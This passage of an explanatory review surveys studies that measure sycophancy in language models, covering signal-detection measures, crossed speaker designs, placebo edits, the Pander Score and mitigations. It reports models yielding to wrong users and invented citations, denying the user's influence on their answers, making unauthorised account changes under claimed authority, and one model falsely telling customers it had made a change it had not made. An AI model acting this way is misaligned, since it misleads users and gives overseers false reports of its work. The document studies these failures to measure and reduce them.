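Basta and colleagues measured both quantities in GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Luna Pro from OpenAI, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Mistral's Ministral 3. They gave each model about 1,860 exam-style questions in subjects including law, health, science and mathematics. They then selected questions that the model answered the same way in all four attempts, taking up to 150 that it got right and up to 150 that it got wrong. A scripted user pressed for a wrong answer to the questions the model had got right and for the correct answer to those it had got wrong.

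The user simply disagreed, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or cited a textbook. No message contained an argument, and the citations only named a book and made a claim about it, such as that it settled the point. The book was fictitious when the user was wrong (such as Kilbride's *Foundations of Clinical Pharmacology*) and real when the user was right (such as Katzung's *Basic and Clinical Pharmacology*). Apart from the book titles, the wording was the same whether the user was right or wrong, so a model could tell which only by working through the question again.

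Each of the four kinds of pressure changed more answers than the neutral re-check did, in every model and both sets. The table compares the results for disagreement and citation.

| Model | Disagreement: yields to wrong / right user | d' | c | Citation: yields to wrong / right user | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Pro | 3% / 40% | 1.63 | 1.08 | 14% / 70% | 1.58 | 0.28 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 4% / 46% | 1.64 | 0.92 | 14% / 67% | 1.50 | 0.32 |
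| Ministral 14B | 53% / 83% | 0.89 | −0.51 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| Ministral 8B | 56% / 84% | 0.85 | −0.56 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 3B | 74% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.95 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 55% / 79% | 0.68 | −0.47 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99% / 99% | unreadable | unreadable | 96% / 98% | unreadable | unreadable |

Only the GPT-6 models discriminated well, with a d' between 1.5 and 1.8 under all four kinds of pressure. For DeepSeek and the Ministral models, d' stayed below 0.9. The GPT-6 models still weren't easy to correct, though. When a user simply disagreed and gave the right answer, Luna Pro kept its mistake 60% of the time.

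Five of the seven models conceded more readily when the user cited a book than when the user simply disagreed. Ministral 3B showed no such effect, and Llama already conceded almost every time. The shift in c was largest for DeepSeek, at −0.93, and smallest for GPT-6 Luna, at −0.23. The differences between the table's columns are larger because its disagreement figures include users who introduced themselves as a student, a manager or a government regulator, and who apparently swayed both models less. Citations also reduced d' in DeepSeek and all three Ministral models. DeepSeek conceded slightly more often to invented books than to real ones, but the difference was within the margin of error.

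Stronger wording had little effect. Four people rated how much pressure each message exerted, from "I disagree with that" to "That answer is simply unacceptable". When Basta and colleagues sent single messages of different strengths, only Ministral 14B yielded more often to the stronger ones. Both GPT-6 models yielded less often, and the other four showed no clear trend. Stronger wording adds no evidence, so it should not change how often a model yields. In conversations that escalated over several messages, models were nearly always most likely to yield to the first one. This may partly be a selection effect, because models received a second message only if they had kept their answer after the first.

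DeepSeek and Ministral 8B, two of the weaker discriminators, did better when nobody proposed an answer. When asked only to double-check, DeepSeek changed none of its correct answers and 12% of its wrong ones, while Ministral 8B changed 4% of its correct answers and 33% of its wrong ones. Their d' values were 1.57 and 1.29, higher than under any kind of pressure. A model can change a wrong answer to another wrong answer, so these figures are not strictly comparable with the others. They still suggest that both models have some ability to spot their own mistakes and use it less when a user supplies an answer.

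Asking a model why it changed its mind is a poor substitute for this comparison. Most of the models denied the influence of the user's message in 1 to 9% of the cases where they had yielded to a wrong user, but Ministral 8B did so in about 30%. Human coders also agreed only moderately on what counted as a denial.

### When d' misleads

Llama's rates are so close to 100% that they are almost useless for measuring discrimination. The value of z is infinite at 0% and 100%, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the number of concessions and 1 to the number of questions before calculating it. If a model yields on all 150 questions in one set and 149 of 150 in the other, that one question moves the corrected d' 0.39 away from zero. Near 50%, one question changes d' by less than 0.02. A tester who sees rates near 100% should use weaker reasons or milder pressure until the model yields only some of the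 time.

d' is imprecise even away from the limits. With about 150 questions per set, GPT-6 Luna's d' under claimed expertise was 1.75, with a 95% interval from 1.43 to 2.16. A test of that size couldn't distinguish the d' of 1.03 in the invented example from 1.12.

The formula for d' also assumes that conviction varies equally widely whether the user is right or wrong, which Basta and colleagues did not test. There is some reason to doubt it. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, studied how well three small, older models' confidence separated their own correct answers from their errors. In all 42 conditions, confidence varied more widely for the correct answers. If conviction behaves the same way under challenge, a change in readiness to concede will look like a change in discrimination. Suppose conviction has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 when the user is wrong,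 and an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5 when the user is right:

| Bar for conceding | Yields to right user | Yields to wrong user | Calculated d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 31% | 1.17 |
| 2.0 | 37% | 2% | 1.67 |

A model's d', which measures how well it tells good reasons from bad ones, might rise by half a point only because the model has become more reluctant to concede. To check for this, a tester can calculate d' at several levels of reluctance and see whether it stays the same. The results for GPT-6 Luna Pro allow a rough check. Its c, which measures reluctance, ranged from 1.08 under disagreement to −0.07 under repetition, while its d' stayed between 1.58 and 1.72. For that model, d' seems reasonably independent of reluctance, at least if the kinds of pressure differ only in how readily they make it concede.

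A further limitation is that the two sets contain different questions. The questions a model gets wrong are probably harder for it, and it may yield more readily on hard questions whether or not the challenge is correct. That would raise d' even if the model could not recognise a correct challenge. Basta and colleagues therefore say that d' describes behaviour on these questions and may not extend to questions on which a model is uncertain. Invented claims avoid the problem, because the true and false ones are equally hard if the tester assigns their truth at random.

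Every citation of a real book supported a correct answer, so a model could do well by recognising famous textbooks without judging the answer. The scripted user also ignored the clarifying questions that models asked in about 17% of conversations, so asking the user for a reason earned no credit.

### Telling a model to demand evidence

If models concede too readily to unsupported claims, the obvious remedy is to tell them not to. Basta and colleagues wrote an instruction to treat insistence, claimed expertise and agreement by others as a reason to re-check an answer but not to change it. The model was to change its answer only for a specific argument or fact that held up, and to ask for a reason if the user gave none. They tried the instruction on three models. These are the results when the user claimed expertise:

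| Model | Instruction | Yields to wrong user | Yields to right user | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | None | 7% | 61% | 1.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Demand evidence | 1% | 32% | 1.86 | 1.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 97% | 99% | unreadable | unreadable |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Demand evidence | 11% | 38% | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Ministral 3B | None | 62% | 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 |
| Ministral 3B | Demand evidence | 78% | 87% | 0.33 | −0.93 |

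GPT-6 Luna lost nearly half of its useful corrections, and its d' rose by less than the margin of error. Llama changed the most, but its starting d' can't be interpreted, so it is unclear how much of the change is better discrimination. Ministral 3B gave in to users who were wrong more often than before.

The instruction mostly shifted bias because it gave the models no new way to tell users who were right from users who were wrong. Both kinds of user said, for example, that they worked in the field, so a model that discounts this claim discounts it for both. Only the re-check can distinguish them, and it depends on the model's knowledge of law or chemistry, which the instruction doesn't improve.

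Llama's response to citations is the most likely exception. With the instruction, it gave in to 70% of users who cited a book and were wrong, and to 97% of those who cited one and were right. Its d' was 0.93 higher than with a general warning not to simply agree with the user. One possible reason is that the citations differed between the two sets, and the instruction may have led Llama to take more account of whether it recognised the book.

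A shift in bias can still be worthwhile, depending on how often users are right. Suppose losing a correct answer and keeping a wrong one are equally bad. On the figures above, the instruction makes GPT-6 Luna keep 6 more of every 100 correct answers that users challenge, but also 29 more of every 100 wrong ones. It reduces errors overall only if users are wrong in at least 83% of challenges. For Llama, the break-even point is about 41%.

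### Decisions with a checkable fact

In the customer-support study, by contrast, the models had a fact that determined the right response. A customer asked to change the email address on an account, which the policy allowed only after verification. A system note, described in the instructions as authoritative, showed whether the customer had passed. The customer then applied much the same pressure as in the question study.

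The five models that never broke the policy still made the change for at least 98% of verified customers. Llama was one of them, although in the question study it had given in to nearly every user who was wrong. It probably did better here because it could read the correct decision from the note, without judging the customer's claims or working out a difficult answer.

The two smaller Ministral models did worse. Ministral 3B made the change without valid verification in 58 of 672 conversations, and in 45 of those the customer had claimed authority. Ministral 8B did so in only 12 of 960, a rate close to that of the best models, but it refused half of the verified customers and falsely told another 20% that it had made the change. A test that counted only unauthorised changes would have missed both faults. All the conversations came from one synthetic scenario with thirty sets of account details,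 so they don't show how the models would act under a vaguer policy.

### How much evidence should move a model

The challenges in the question study contained no real evidence, so they can't show whether a model responds more to strong evidence than to weak. The biological benchmark by Igoe and colleagues tests this directly. The weight that a model gives to each experimental result, in decibans, is

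weight = 10 × log₁₀(odds after / odds before)

Going from a probability of 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the odds by 4, a weight of about 6 decibans. The models generally shifted more than the outcomes justified. We can measure this with a slope, which is 1 if the shifts are the right size on average and lower if they are too large. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, the slope was only 0.13 when the model answered without reasoning first. A result that made this model raise its odds tenfold justified raising them by a factor of about 1.35.

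Over 16 results, this version of Qwen3 also moved the furthest toward the truth on average, by 4.4 decibans, while Claude Opus 5 moved the least, by 1.4. Yet Qwen3 made the worst forecasts. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false), was 0.33, compared with 0.28 for Opus 5. Lower scores are better, and always answering 0.5 would score 0.25. Given one true and one false hypothesis, Qwen3 gave the true one the higher probability about 66% of the time and Opus 5 about 75%.

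A model can shift a lot and still predict well. A version of Qwen3 that the researchers trained as a classifier on this task moved almost as far, by 3.7 decibans, and had the best Brier score, 0.18. So neither the distance a model moves nor the rate at which it yields shows how well it weighs evidence. The slope is a better measure, but each probability in this analysis came from a single reply, so random variation between replies counted as a response to evidence and made the models' overreaction look worse than it was. Averaging several replies at each step would reduce the problem.

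Igoe and colleagues also checked whether weights of evidence are additive, an assumption behind any threshold in log-odds. A supporting and a refuting result shown together should change the model's log-odds by the sum of their separate effects. For the untrained Qwen3, the change differed from that sum by 7.5 decibans, a factor of more than five in the odds.

Training made the model better at telling true hypotheses from false ones, which the instruction to demand evidence had mostly failed to do. One trained version that still answered in text ranked a true hypothesis above a false one 77% of the time, up from 66%, and its slope rose to 0.89. But when the researchers trained the classifier on two fields of biology and tested it on the third, it kept 58 to 86% of the improvement in how well its probabilities matched the outcomes and almost none of the improvement in separating true hypotheses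 from false ones.

### Asking a model to grade the evidence

Asking a model how strong a reason is may not be a reliable substitute for these comparisons. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) asked 22 open models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters to grade the evidence behind short medical claims as high, moderate, low or very low. Tayebi Arasteh also trained a probe on each model's internal activity to predict the official grades. The models' stated grades matched the official ones for about 22% of claims, where random guessing would match 25%. The probes matched them for about 47%.

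The 47% is slightly below the 48.5% that answering "low" every time would have scored, since nearly half of the test claims had that grade. Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because a constant answer gets no credit. The probes' output had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the official grade, while the models' stated grades had a correlation of about −0.03, or 0.08 when the prompt included examples. So the models' internal activity contained information about the grade that didn't appear in their answers.

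That information came mostly from vocabulary. A classifier that used only the wording of the claims predicted the grades better than any of the probes, and adding a model's internal activity didn't improve it for any model. Probes trained on two grading systems performed at about chance on the third. The models had little information to judge from, since they received a brief claim without the study behind it. About 96% of the graded claims also came from a single database of trials. The results show that a model's stated grade can be worthless, but they don't establish that its internal activity tracks how strong the evidence is. A tester who uses a probe should therefore compare it with a simple word-based classifier.

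### Reading the threshold, d' and c together

The acceptance threshold, d' and c measure different things, and only some combinations of their values indicate susceptibility to weak reasons. In the table below, a hit means the model accepted a claim when given a good reason, and a false alarm means it accepted a claim when given a worthless one.

| d' | c | Acceptance threshold | Interpretation |
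|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly above zero | Negative | Low | Susceptible to weak reasons if the stability threshold is much higher; merely lenient if the two thresholds are close |
| Clearly above zero | Positive | High | Cautious |
| Near zero | Negative | At or below the weakest reason tested | Indifferent to evidence, and accepts almost anything |
| Near zero | Positive | Above the strongest reason tested | Indifferent to evidence, and rejects almost anything |
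| Unreadable because both rates are near 0% or 100% | Extreme | Outside the tested range | No conclusion until the tester changes the reasons or the pressure |

The bridge model belongs in the first row. It has a d' of 2.29, a c of −0.50 and an acceptance threshold of 0.85, well below its stability threshold of 2.20. A model that accepted the claim in 76% of runs on the 90% source and 74% on the coin-flip source would also reach the 75% cut-off, but with a d' of only 0.06. That model would be ignoring the quality of the source, and a threshold would not show this.

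The value of c depends on which reasons the tester compares. If the 60% source replaces the 90% source as the good reason, the bridge model's hit rate falls from 95% to 44%, its d' falls to 0.49, and its c rises from −0.50 to +0.40. The same model now looks reluctant to concede instead of ready to, so the choice of reasons can change which row of the table a model falls into. Values of c are therefore comparable between models only if every model received the same good and worthless reasons.

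## Separating weak reasons from deference to the user

When a user gives a model a weak reason, the message also conveys the user's opinion, so the model may be responding to either. A tester can separate the two effects by attributing the same reason to the user in some runs and to someone else in others.

### The crossed design

The simplest version crosses two reasons with two speakers. For the bridge, the weak reason could be a guidebook that is right 60% of the time, and the strong one an archive that is right 80% of the time. In half of the runs, the user says "I think the bridge was built before 1900" and cites one of the two. In the other half, the user reports that a passer-by thinks so and cites the same source. Suppose the model accepts the claim at these invented rates:

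| | User | Third party | Added by the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reason | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Strong reason | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
| Added by the better reason | 20 points | 33 points | |

Acceptance is 15 points higher when the user gives the weak reason than when the passer-by does, but only 2 points higher for the strong reason. The model still accepts the claim 45% of the time when the passer-by gives the weak reason, so deference explains a quarter of the acceptance in the first cell and something else explains the rest. Testing only with users would also make the model seem less sensitive to evidence than it is, because the strong reason adds 33 points when the passer-by gives it but only 20 when the user does (bottom row).

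The user's effect could be smaller in the second row only because high acceptance rates have less room to rise. Converting the rates to log-odds allows for this, and the effect still falls from 0.61 to 0.12. A bigger worry is having too few runs. With 100 independent runs per condition, the margin of error is about 14 points on the 15-point effect and about 18 points on the difference between the 15-point and 2-point effects. A test of that size would barely detect the user's effect and couldn't establish that it is larger for weak reasons.

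The two speakers also have to be equally well informed. A user who mentions living beside the bridge is a better source than a passer-by, so a model would be right to trust the user more. A subtler problem is that the passer-by's opinion reaches the model through the user, who may seem to share it. Putting the passer-by's words in a document weakens the impression that the user agrees, and having the user disagree with them reverses it.

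Finally, the tester has to measure the baseline, acceptance of the claim with no reason, separately for each speaker.

### Placebo edits

Some of the passer-by's 45% may not be a response to anybody's opinion. Models are sensitive to small changes in a prompt, so an added sentence can change an answer regardless of its content. *Towards a Science of Evals for Sycophancy* (andrejfsantos, 2025), a course project on the forum LessWrong, measured this effect in Mistral 7B on multiple-choice science questions. It used placebo edits, which keep the form of the added text but remove the opinion.

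| Text added to the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| "I think the answer is", followed by a wrong option | 41% |
| The same words with no option named | 74% |
| An unrelated passage that happens to name a wrong option | 56% |
| The same passage with a neutral word instead of the option | 68% |

Sycophancy accounts for about 22 points of the 34-point fall from 75% to 41%, although the usual method would attribute the whole fall to it. This estimate subtracts the effects of the unfinished sentence and of merely naming an option. The unfinished sentence alone lowered the score by about 1 point. The unrelated passages, one of which described the shopfront of a business called "Answer A", lowered it by 19 points when they named a wrong option and by 7 when they didn't, so merely naming the option lowered it by about 12.

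The subtraction assumes that the effects add up, which andrejfsantos did not test. A newer or larger model might give quite different proportions, but the method is easy enough to repeat for every model. For the bridge, one placebo is "I think the bridge was built at some point", which takes no position. Another is "My great-grandmother was born before 1900", which repeats the key words without supporting the claim. If acceptance rises with either sentence, the model is responding to the text rather than to an opinion or a reason.

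In the crossed design, the user and the passer-by make the same claim in nearly the same words, so this kind of error largely cancels out of the 15-point difference between them but still affects the 45% figure.

### BASIL and the model's own Bayesian standard

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of a user's opinion with that of a third party's on questions that have no certain answer. Models estimated how a conversation would end, whether an action was moral, or whether people in a given country would find it acceptable. The researchers gave a piece of evidence with each question, then added an opinion attributed either to somebody with a common first name or to "I". The table gives the average shift toward the stated opinion, in log-odds.

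| Model | Shift when a third party holds the opinion | Further shift when the user holds it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | −0.08 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | −0.04 | 1.16 |

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.2-3B shifted by fairly similar total amounts, 0.40 and 0.55, but for different reasons. About four-fifths of GPT-4o-mini's shift occurred when a named stranger held the opinion, while Llama 3.2-3B shifted only when the user held it. None of the six models is a current frontier model, but the results show that both patterns exist and that a test that used only the user's opinions would miss the difference.

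Atwell and colleagues also asked whether the user's opinion moved each model closer to a Bayesian answer or further from it. They calculated the Bayesian answer from the model's own estimates, so they didn't need to know the correct answers. Each model gave three numbers: its starting credence p in the claim, the probability a of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and the probability b of seeing it if the claim is false. The strength of the evidence is a/b, and using it to update p by Bayes' rule gives the warranted credence, the one the model should have reached.

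Suppose a model gives a claim a prior probability of 0.5, and gives the evidence a probability of 0.7 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. Its warranted credence is then 0.7. If the model updates too little, it might report 0.60 before hearing the user's opinion and 0.68 afterwards. Its error falls from 0.10 to 0.02, even though the user has supplied no evidence. If it updates too much, the same shift might take it from 0.80 to 0.88, raising its error from 0.10 to 0.18. Sycophancy can therefore offset under-updating and make a model look more rational than it is.

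The user's opinion raised GPT-4o-mini's typical error by 0.097 among answers that were already above the warranted credence and lowered it by 0.104 among answers that were below it. These changes offset each other, so the overall error hardly changed, and a tester who looked only at that figure would conclude that the user's opinion made no difference. The error had to rise in the first group because answers that were already too high moved higher. The fall in the second group is more informative, because a large enough push would have overshot the warranted credence and increased the error.

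This standard gives the user's opinion no weight, so it would count a sensible response to a well-informed user as an error. It also tests only whether a model's estimates are consistent with each other, so a model with badly wrong estimates of a and b could pass.

Atwell and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training Llama 3.2-1B to give answers consistent with Bayes' rule. Their results show why the third-party condition is worth keeping. In one version, the extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12, but this was partly because the model became easier for a third party to sway. The shift for a third party rose from −0.04 to 0.66.

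### The Pander Score

BASIL asks models for percentages, whereas users mostly read ordinary prose, in which a model can defer by sounding a little more hopeful. Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026), in *Pander Score*, measure this kind of deference as a slope. For each claim, they fit a line:

log-odds of the answer's credence = baseline for the claim + slope × log-odds of the user's credence

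Both credences are what a reader would infer from the text. The Pander Score is the average slope across claims, multiplied by 100. A score of 0 means the answers don't follow the user's stance, and a score of 100 means they shift as much as the user's stance does.

A score of 20 means that the answer moves a fifth as far as the user's apparent credence, measured in log-odds. For example, if the user's apparent credence goes from 0.2 to 0.8, its log-odds rise from −1.39 to 1.39, a change of 2.77. The answer's log-odds rise by a fifth of this, 0.55, so an answer that started at 0.50 (log-odds of 0) ends at about 0.64.

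The test covers 349 claims in seven subject areas. Each claim has 32 user messages, ranging from sceptical to convinced. Two judge models read the messages and the answers separately. They estimate what someone who wrote the text would consider a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if the claim is true. If their estimates differ by more than 0.2, the researchers discard the item.

A slope counts as sycophancy only if the user's stance provides no new evidence. Botas and colleagues therefore chose claims about which an ordinary user is unlikely to know anything the model doesn't, and had the messages written without evidence. The two judges also screened every message, and any message that either judge flagged was removed. One judge flagged only 0.6% of messages and the other 1.5%, and they rarely flagged the same ones. The screen therefore adds little assurance, and the control depends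 mainly on the choice of claims and how the messages were written.

The judges did well in validation. In two runs on 100 claims chosen to range from clearly false to clearly true, the median credence fell in the intended range 96.5% of the time. When the judges scored the same answer for a claim and for its negation, the two credences summed to within 0.03 of 1 on average. The median correlation between their scores and the human consensus was 0.77 for answers and 0.83 for user messages.

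The August 2026 results cover 18 models. The table shows six flagship models and what an answer of 0.50 would become if the user's credence rose from 0.2 to 0.8.

| Model | Score in conversation | 0.50 becomes | Score on assigned tasks | 0.50 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 28 | 0.68 | 70 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 16 | 0.61 | 65 | 0.86 |
| Grok 4.6 | 14 | 0.60 | 34 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | 0.55 | 18 | 0.62 |
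| Muse Spark 1.1 | 5 | 0.53 | 17 | 0.62 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 0.51 | 19 | 0.63 |

All 18 models deferred more when the user assigned a task that assumed the claim was true than when the user discussed the claim. Going along with a premise is often harmless, as when someone preparing for a debate asks for arguments on one side. The researchers therefore kept only tasks where a second pair of judges were both at least 90% certain that accuracy mattered. In one task, a user asked for signage containing an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated figure, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the signage and corrected the figure.

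The ranking of models is more trustworthy than the scores themselves. Two models wrote the user messages, and in conversation every tested model scored 8 to 22 points higher on the messages from GPT-5.4-mini than on those from Gemini 3 Flash, a gap as large as most of the differences in the table. Even Claude Fable 5's score of 1 combines two scores at least 8 points apart. On assigned tasks, switching from one judge to the other changed the scores by 6 to 34 points but hardly changed the order.

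The Pander Score has no third-party condition, so a model that echoed any opinion in its prompt would score the same as one that echoed only the user's. Botas and colleagues note that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs would also get a good (low) score, and that a model that refused more tasks might too.

### Evidence and pressure in the same prompt

*Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether better evidence protects a model from user pressure, using 19 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. The test used 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, a government report whose authors rate their confidence in each finding as very high, high, medium or low. The models had to reproduce that rating from the claim alone, or from the claim and one, two or three further passages: the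 evidence, the research gaps, and the authors' explanation of their confidence. The user either stayed neutral or pressed for a wrong rating by stating a belief, expressing doubt or citing researchers.

Without pressure, more context generally improved accuracy. These are the results when the user claimed that researchers disagreed with the correct rating:

| Model | Claim alone | With evidence | With research gaps added | With the authors' explanation added |
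|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4% | 38% | 36% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7% | 27% | 29% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 27% | 17% | 12% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 24% | 19% | 50% |

Evidence made the first two models much harder to mislead and the last two somewhat easier to mislead, especially once the prompt mentioned research gaps. The results in the final column are less impressive than they look, because the authors' explanation describes their confidence in the same terms as the rating scale, which nearly gives away the answer. Even so, all four models got at least 41% of the ratings wrong. About 54% of the claims are rated "high", so a model could match or beat two of the four by always giving that answer. The smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, scored 54.2% on the claim alone both with and without this pressure, probably because it gave nearly the same answer every time rather than because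 it resisted the pressure.

A gap in the research is a reason for less confidence, even if a weak one, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole effect of research gaps to sycophancy. For the 76% of claims rated high or very high, the user was also pressing for a low rating, so the weak reason and the pressure both favored a lower rating. The fair comparison is between neutral and pressured prompts with the same passages, because a genuine response to the gaps would appear in both.

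The wording of the messages is another difficulty, because each one specified a rating and then added "Please rate it accordingly". A model that complied may have been following an instruction rather than deferring to an opinion, and the Pander Score results suggest that this difference matters. Even the sceptical message, which included "are you sure", proposed a different rating rather than only expressing doubt.

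Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to side with the same argument when a user raised it in a follow-up message to rebut their answer than when they judged both arguments side by side. The rebuttals ranged from a full chain of reasoning to a bare answer or a casual "Are you sure?", and casual wording swayed the models more than formal criticism did.

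The argument was the same in both settings, so its strength can't explain why the follow-up was more persuasive. The model may have deferred to the user, but it may also have given more weight to the latest message or treated any follow-up as a correction. To separate deference from the other two explanations, a tester could add a follow-up in which the user passes on a stranger's rebuttal without taking sides. If that is as persuasive as the user's own rebuttal, the conversational format is responsible rather than deference.

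### Approval-seeking or ordinary updating

There are two main accounts of why models defer to users. The first is that training teaches them to seek approval. People tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them, and developers train models to earn high ratings, so training rewards agreement even when the user is mistaken. The second, which Shapira and colleagues defend, is that a model revises its answers in response to any relevant claim in its prompt, and sycophancy occurs when it gives the user's word too much weight.

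Changing who makes a claim can help testers tell deference to the user from updating on evidence. A model that changes its answers only to agree with the user is unlikely to accept a claim from a stranger or a textbook, while a model that updates on evidence would accept claims from them too, and more readily the more reliable the source seems. Tests in which only the user makes claims often can't distinguish the two. For instance, *Echoes of Agreement* (2025) found that models shifted more toward a user's political stance when the user's argument was stronger. The study presents this as sycophancy, but updating would produce the same result.

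Shapira and colleagues varied the source of a suggested answer in multiple-choice tests of GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each suggestion was the wrong option that another model had found most plausible, and it came from the user, a friend or stranger, an expert, a reference work, several sources in agreement or a lookup tool. Credible sources had more influence, as described earlier, which the updating account predicts.

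The researchers then made the user and a source disagree. The user believed one wrong answer, and the source, such as a professor, gave another. They tested each pair of answers twice, swapping which speaker gave which answer. When the models changed their answers, they sided with the professor more often than with the user. This is hard to explain if the models changed their answers mainly to please the user, because the user had stated a preference and the professor wasn't part of the conversation.

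The user's opinion swayed the model more than a neutral third party's did, which may partly reflect approval-seeking. But the third party's opinion was second-hand, and a model might reasonably give hearsay less weight. There is other evidence that the user's role matters. *Measuring Sycophancy of Language Models in Multi-turn Dialogues* (Hong, Byun and colleagues, 2025) found that having a model adopt a third-person perspective reduced sycophancy by up to 63.8% in a debate setting.

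### The private grader

If a model agrees with users to win their approval, it should agree less when they can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models in some runs that the user would see the answer and might reply, and in others that only an independent grader would see it. The user's false belief had a similar effect on the models' answers in both cases.

This null result would be uninformative if the models had ignored the instructions, so the researchers ran two checks. First, they asked the models who would receive the answer and what determined the score. Second, they added a choice between two options, one of which earned points only if the user received the response. In some versions, the better option depended on who received the response, so a model had to use that information to score well.

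With those checks, the result is good evidence that the models didn't need an approving audience to defer. It is much weaker evidence about where the habit came from. A model that learned to agree from human ratings might agree with users whoever is watching, just as a person who learned politeness to please strict parents may stay polite when alone. The two accounts are therefore compatible if one describes how training gave the user's word too much weight and the other describes how the model treats the user's word now.

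The design may also have made approval-seeking hard to detect. In both conditions, the instructions said that the score depended only on factual correctness and not on the user's approval. A model that seeks approval as a way to score well had no reason to do so in either condition. The model also answered in single letters, so it couldn't soften a disagreement. A more direct test would vary whether the user's rating counts toward the score and let the model answer in prose.

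Suppose the user's belief raises the model's error rate by 30 percentage points when the user can see the answers and by 28 when only the grader can, with a margin of error of 5 points on the difference. The audience could then account for as many as 7 of the 30 points, and a tester should report that upper limit rather than say that the audience has no effect.

### Shared weights

If sycophancy is part of ordinary updating, weakening sycophancy should also weaken updating. Shapira and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by pruning, or setting some of a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) to zero. They looked for weights whose removal would make sycophantic answers less likely, excluding those that mattered most for neutral questions and general instructions. They removed 1,000 weights from each model, about one in ten million. None of the examples used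 to choose the weights involved an outside source.

Pruning reduced the share of answers that the models changed under user influence from 57% to 38% for Llama and from 51% to 29% for Qwen. Removing 1,000 similar weights at random had almost no effect. The next table shows how far, in log-odds, the models moved toward an answer that somebody asserted.

| Assertion | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
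|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer from the user | 5.9 | 3.0 | 19.1 | 13.3 |
| Correct answer from a reliable source | 6.1 | 2.9 | 24.9 | 18.7 |
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.6 | 3.6 | 16.4 | 9.4 |
| Wrong answer from a reliable source | 6.5 | 3.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |

The intervention made both models less responsive to reliable sources as well as to users, including when the source was right. Llama lost about half of its movement toward correct answers and 35 to 40% of its movement toward wrong ones. Qwen lost a larger share of its movement toward wrong answers than toward correct ones.

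The figures before pruning also show that the user had too much influence. On a question with four options, a source that is right 90% of the time justifies a shift of 3.3. Llama shifted 5.6 toward a wrong answer when the user asserted it without evidence, and only slightly more when the answer came from a source described as reliable.

When the researchers repeated the selection using only reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same as before. Repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70 to 85%. The two behaviours therefore share only some of the weights they depend on.

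Simple repetition may explain part of the result. Every assertion named an option, and andrejfsantos found that a model may choose an option just because the prompt repeats it. The pruned weights might support that tendency. The runs in which the speaker doubted an answer without proposing another partly test this. In Llama, pruning removed only 11 to 17% of the movement in those runs, compared with 35 to 53% when the speaker named an answer, so repetition could explain much of the effect. In Qwen, pruning removed 34 to 41% after doubts and 25 to 43% after assertions, which fits this explanation poorly. A placebo that names an option without endorsing it would test the explanation more directly.

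### What mitigations cost

Deference and useful updating are also linked in unmodified models. In the earlier comparison, Opus 5 resisted both users and credible sources, while Sonnet 5 usually followed both. Opus 5 might have been more confident in its first answers, so the researchers also compared each model with and without mitigations. They added instructions that warned only against deferring to the user, and in the open models they also adjusted internal activity. Mitigations that made a model follow the user less generally made it follow reliable sources less too. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 for the frontier models and 0.90 for the open ones.

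Some mitigations also hurt general performance. One instruction cut the share of answers that Llama changed under user influence from 57% to 22%, a better result than pruning. But it also lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57% to 36%, while pruning left the score unchanged.

The same instruction worked much less well when the user offered a reason, even an empty one. In some runs, the user just disagreed with the model's answer. In others, the user added a rationale with no content, such as that eliminating the alternatives supported a different option. These are the shares of answers that the models changed:

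| Model | User's message | No mitigation | With the instruction | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Disagreement only | 85% | 25% | 49% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Disagreement with an empty rationale | 90% | 79% | 55% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Disagreement only | 38% | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Disagreement with an empty rationale | 72% | 70% | 46% |

For Qwen, the empty rationale nearly doubled the share of changed answers. For Llama, it made little difference at first, because the model already changed its answer for most users who disagreed. After the instruction removed most of that deference, Llama kept its answer in three-quarters of cases of bare disagreement but changed it in nearly four-fifths of cases where the disagreement came with an empty rationale. The two kinds of message also differed in other wording, and both models are small. Even so, a tester who measured only bare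 disagreement would have concluded that the instruction had largely fixed the problem in Llama, and would have missed how often the model still accepted an empty rationale.

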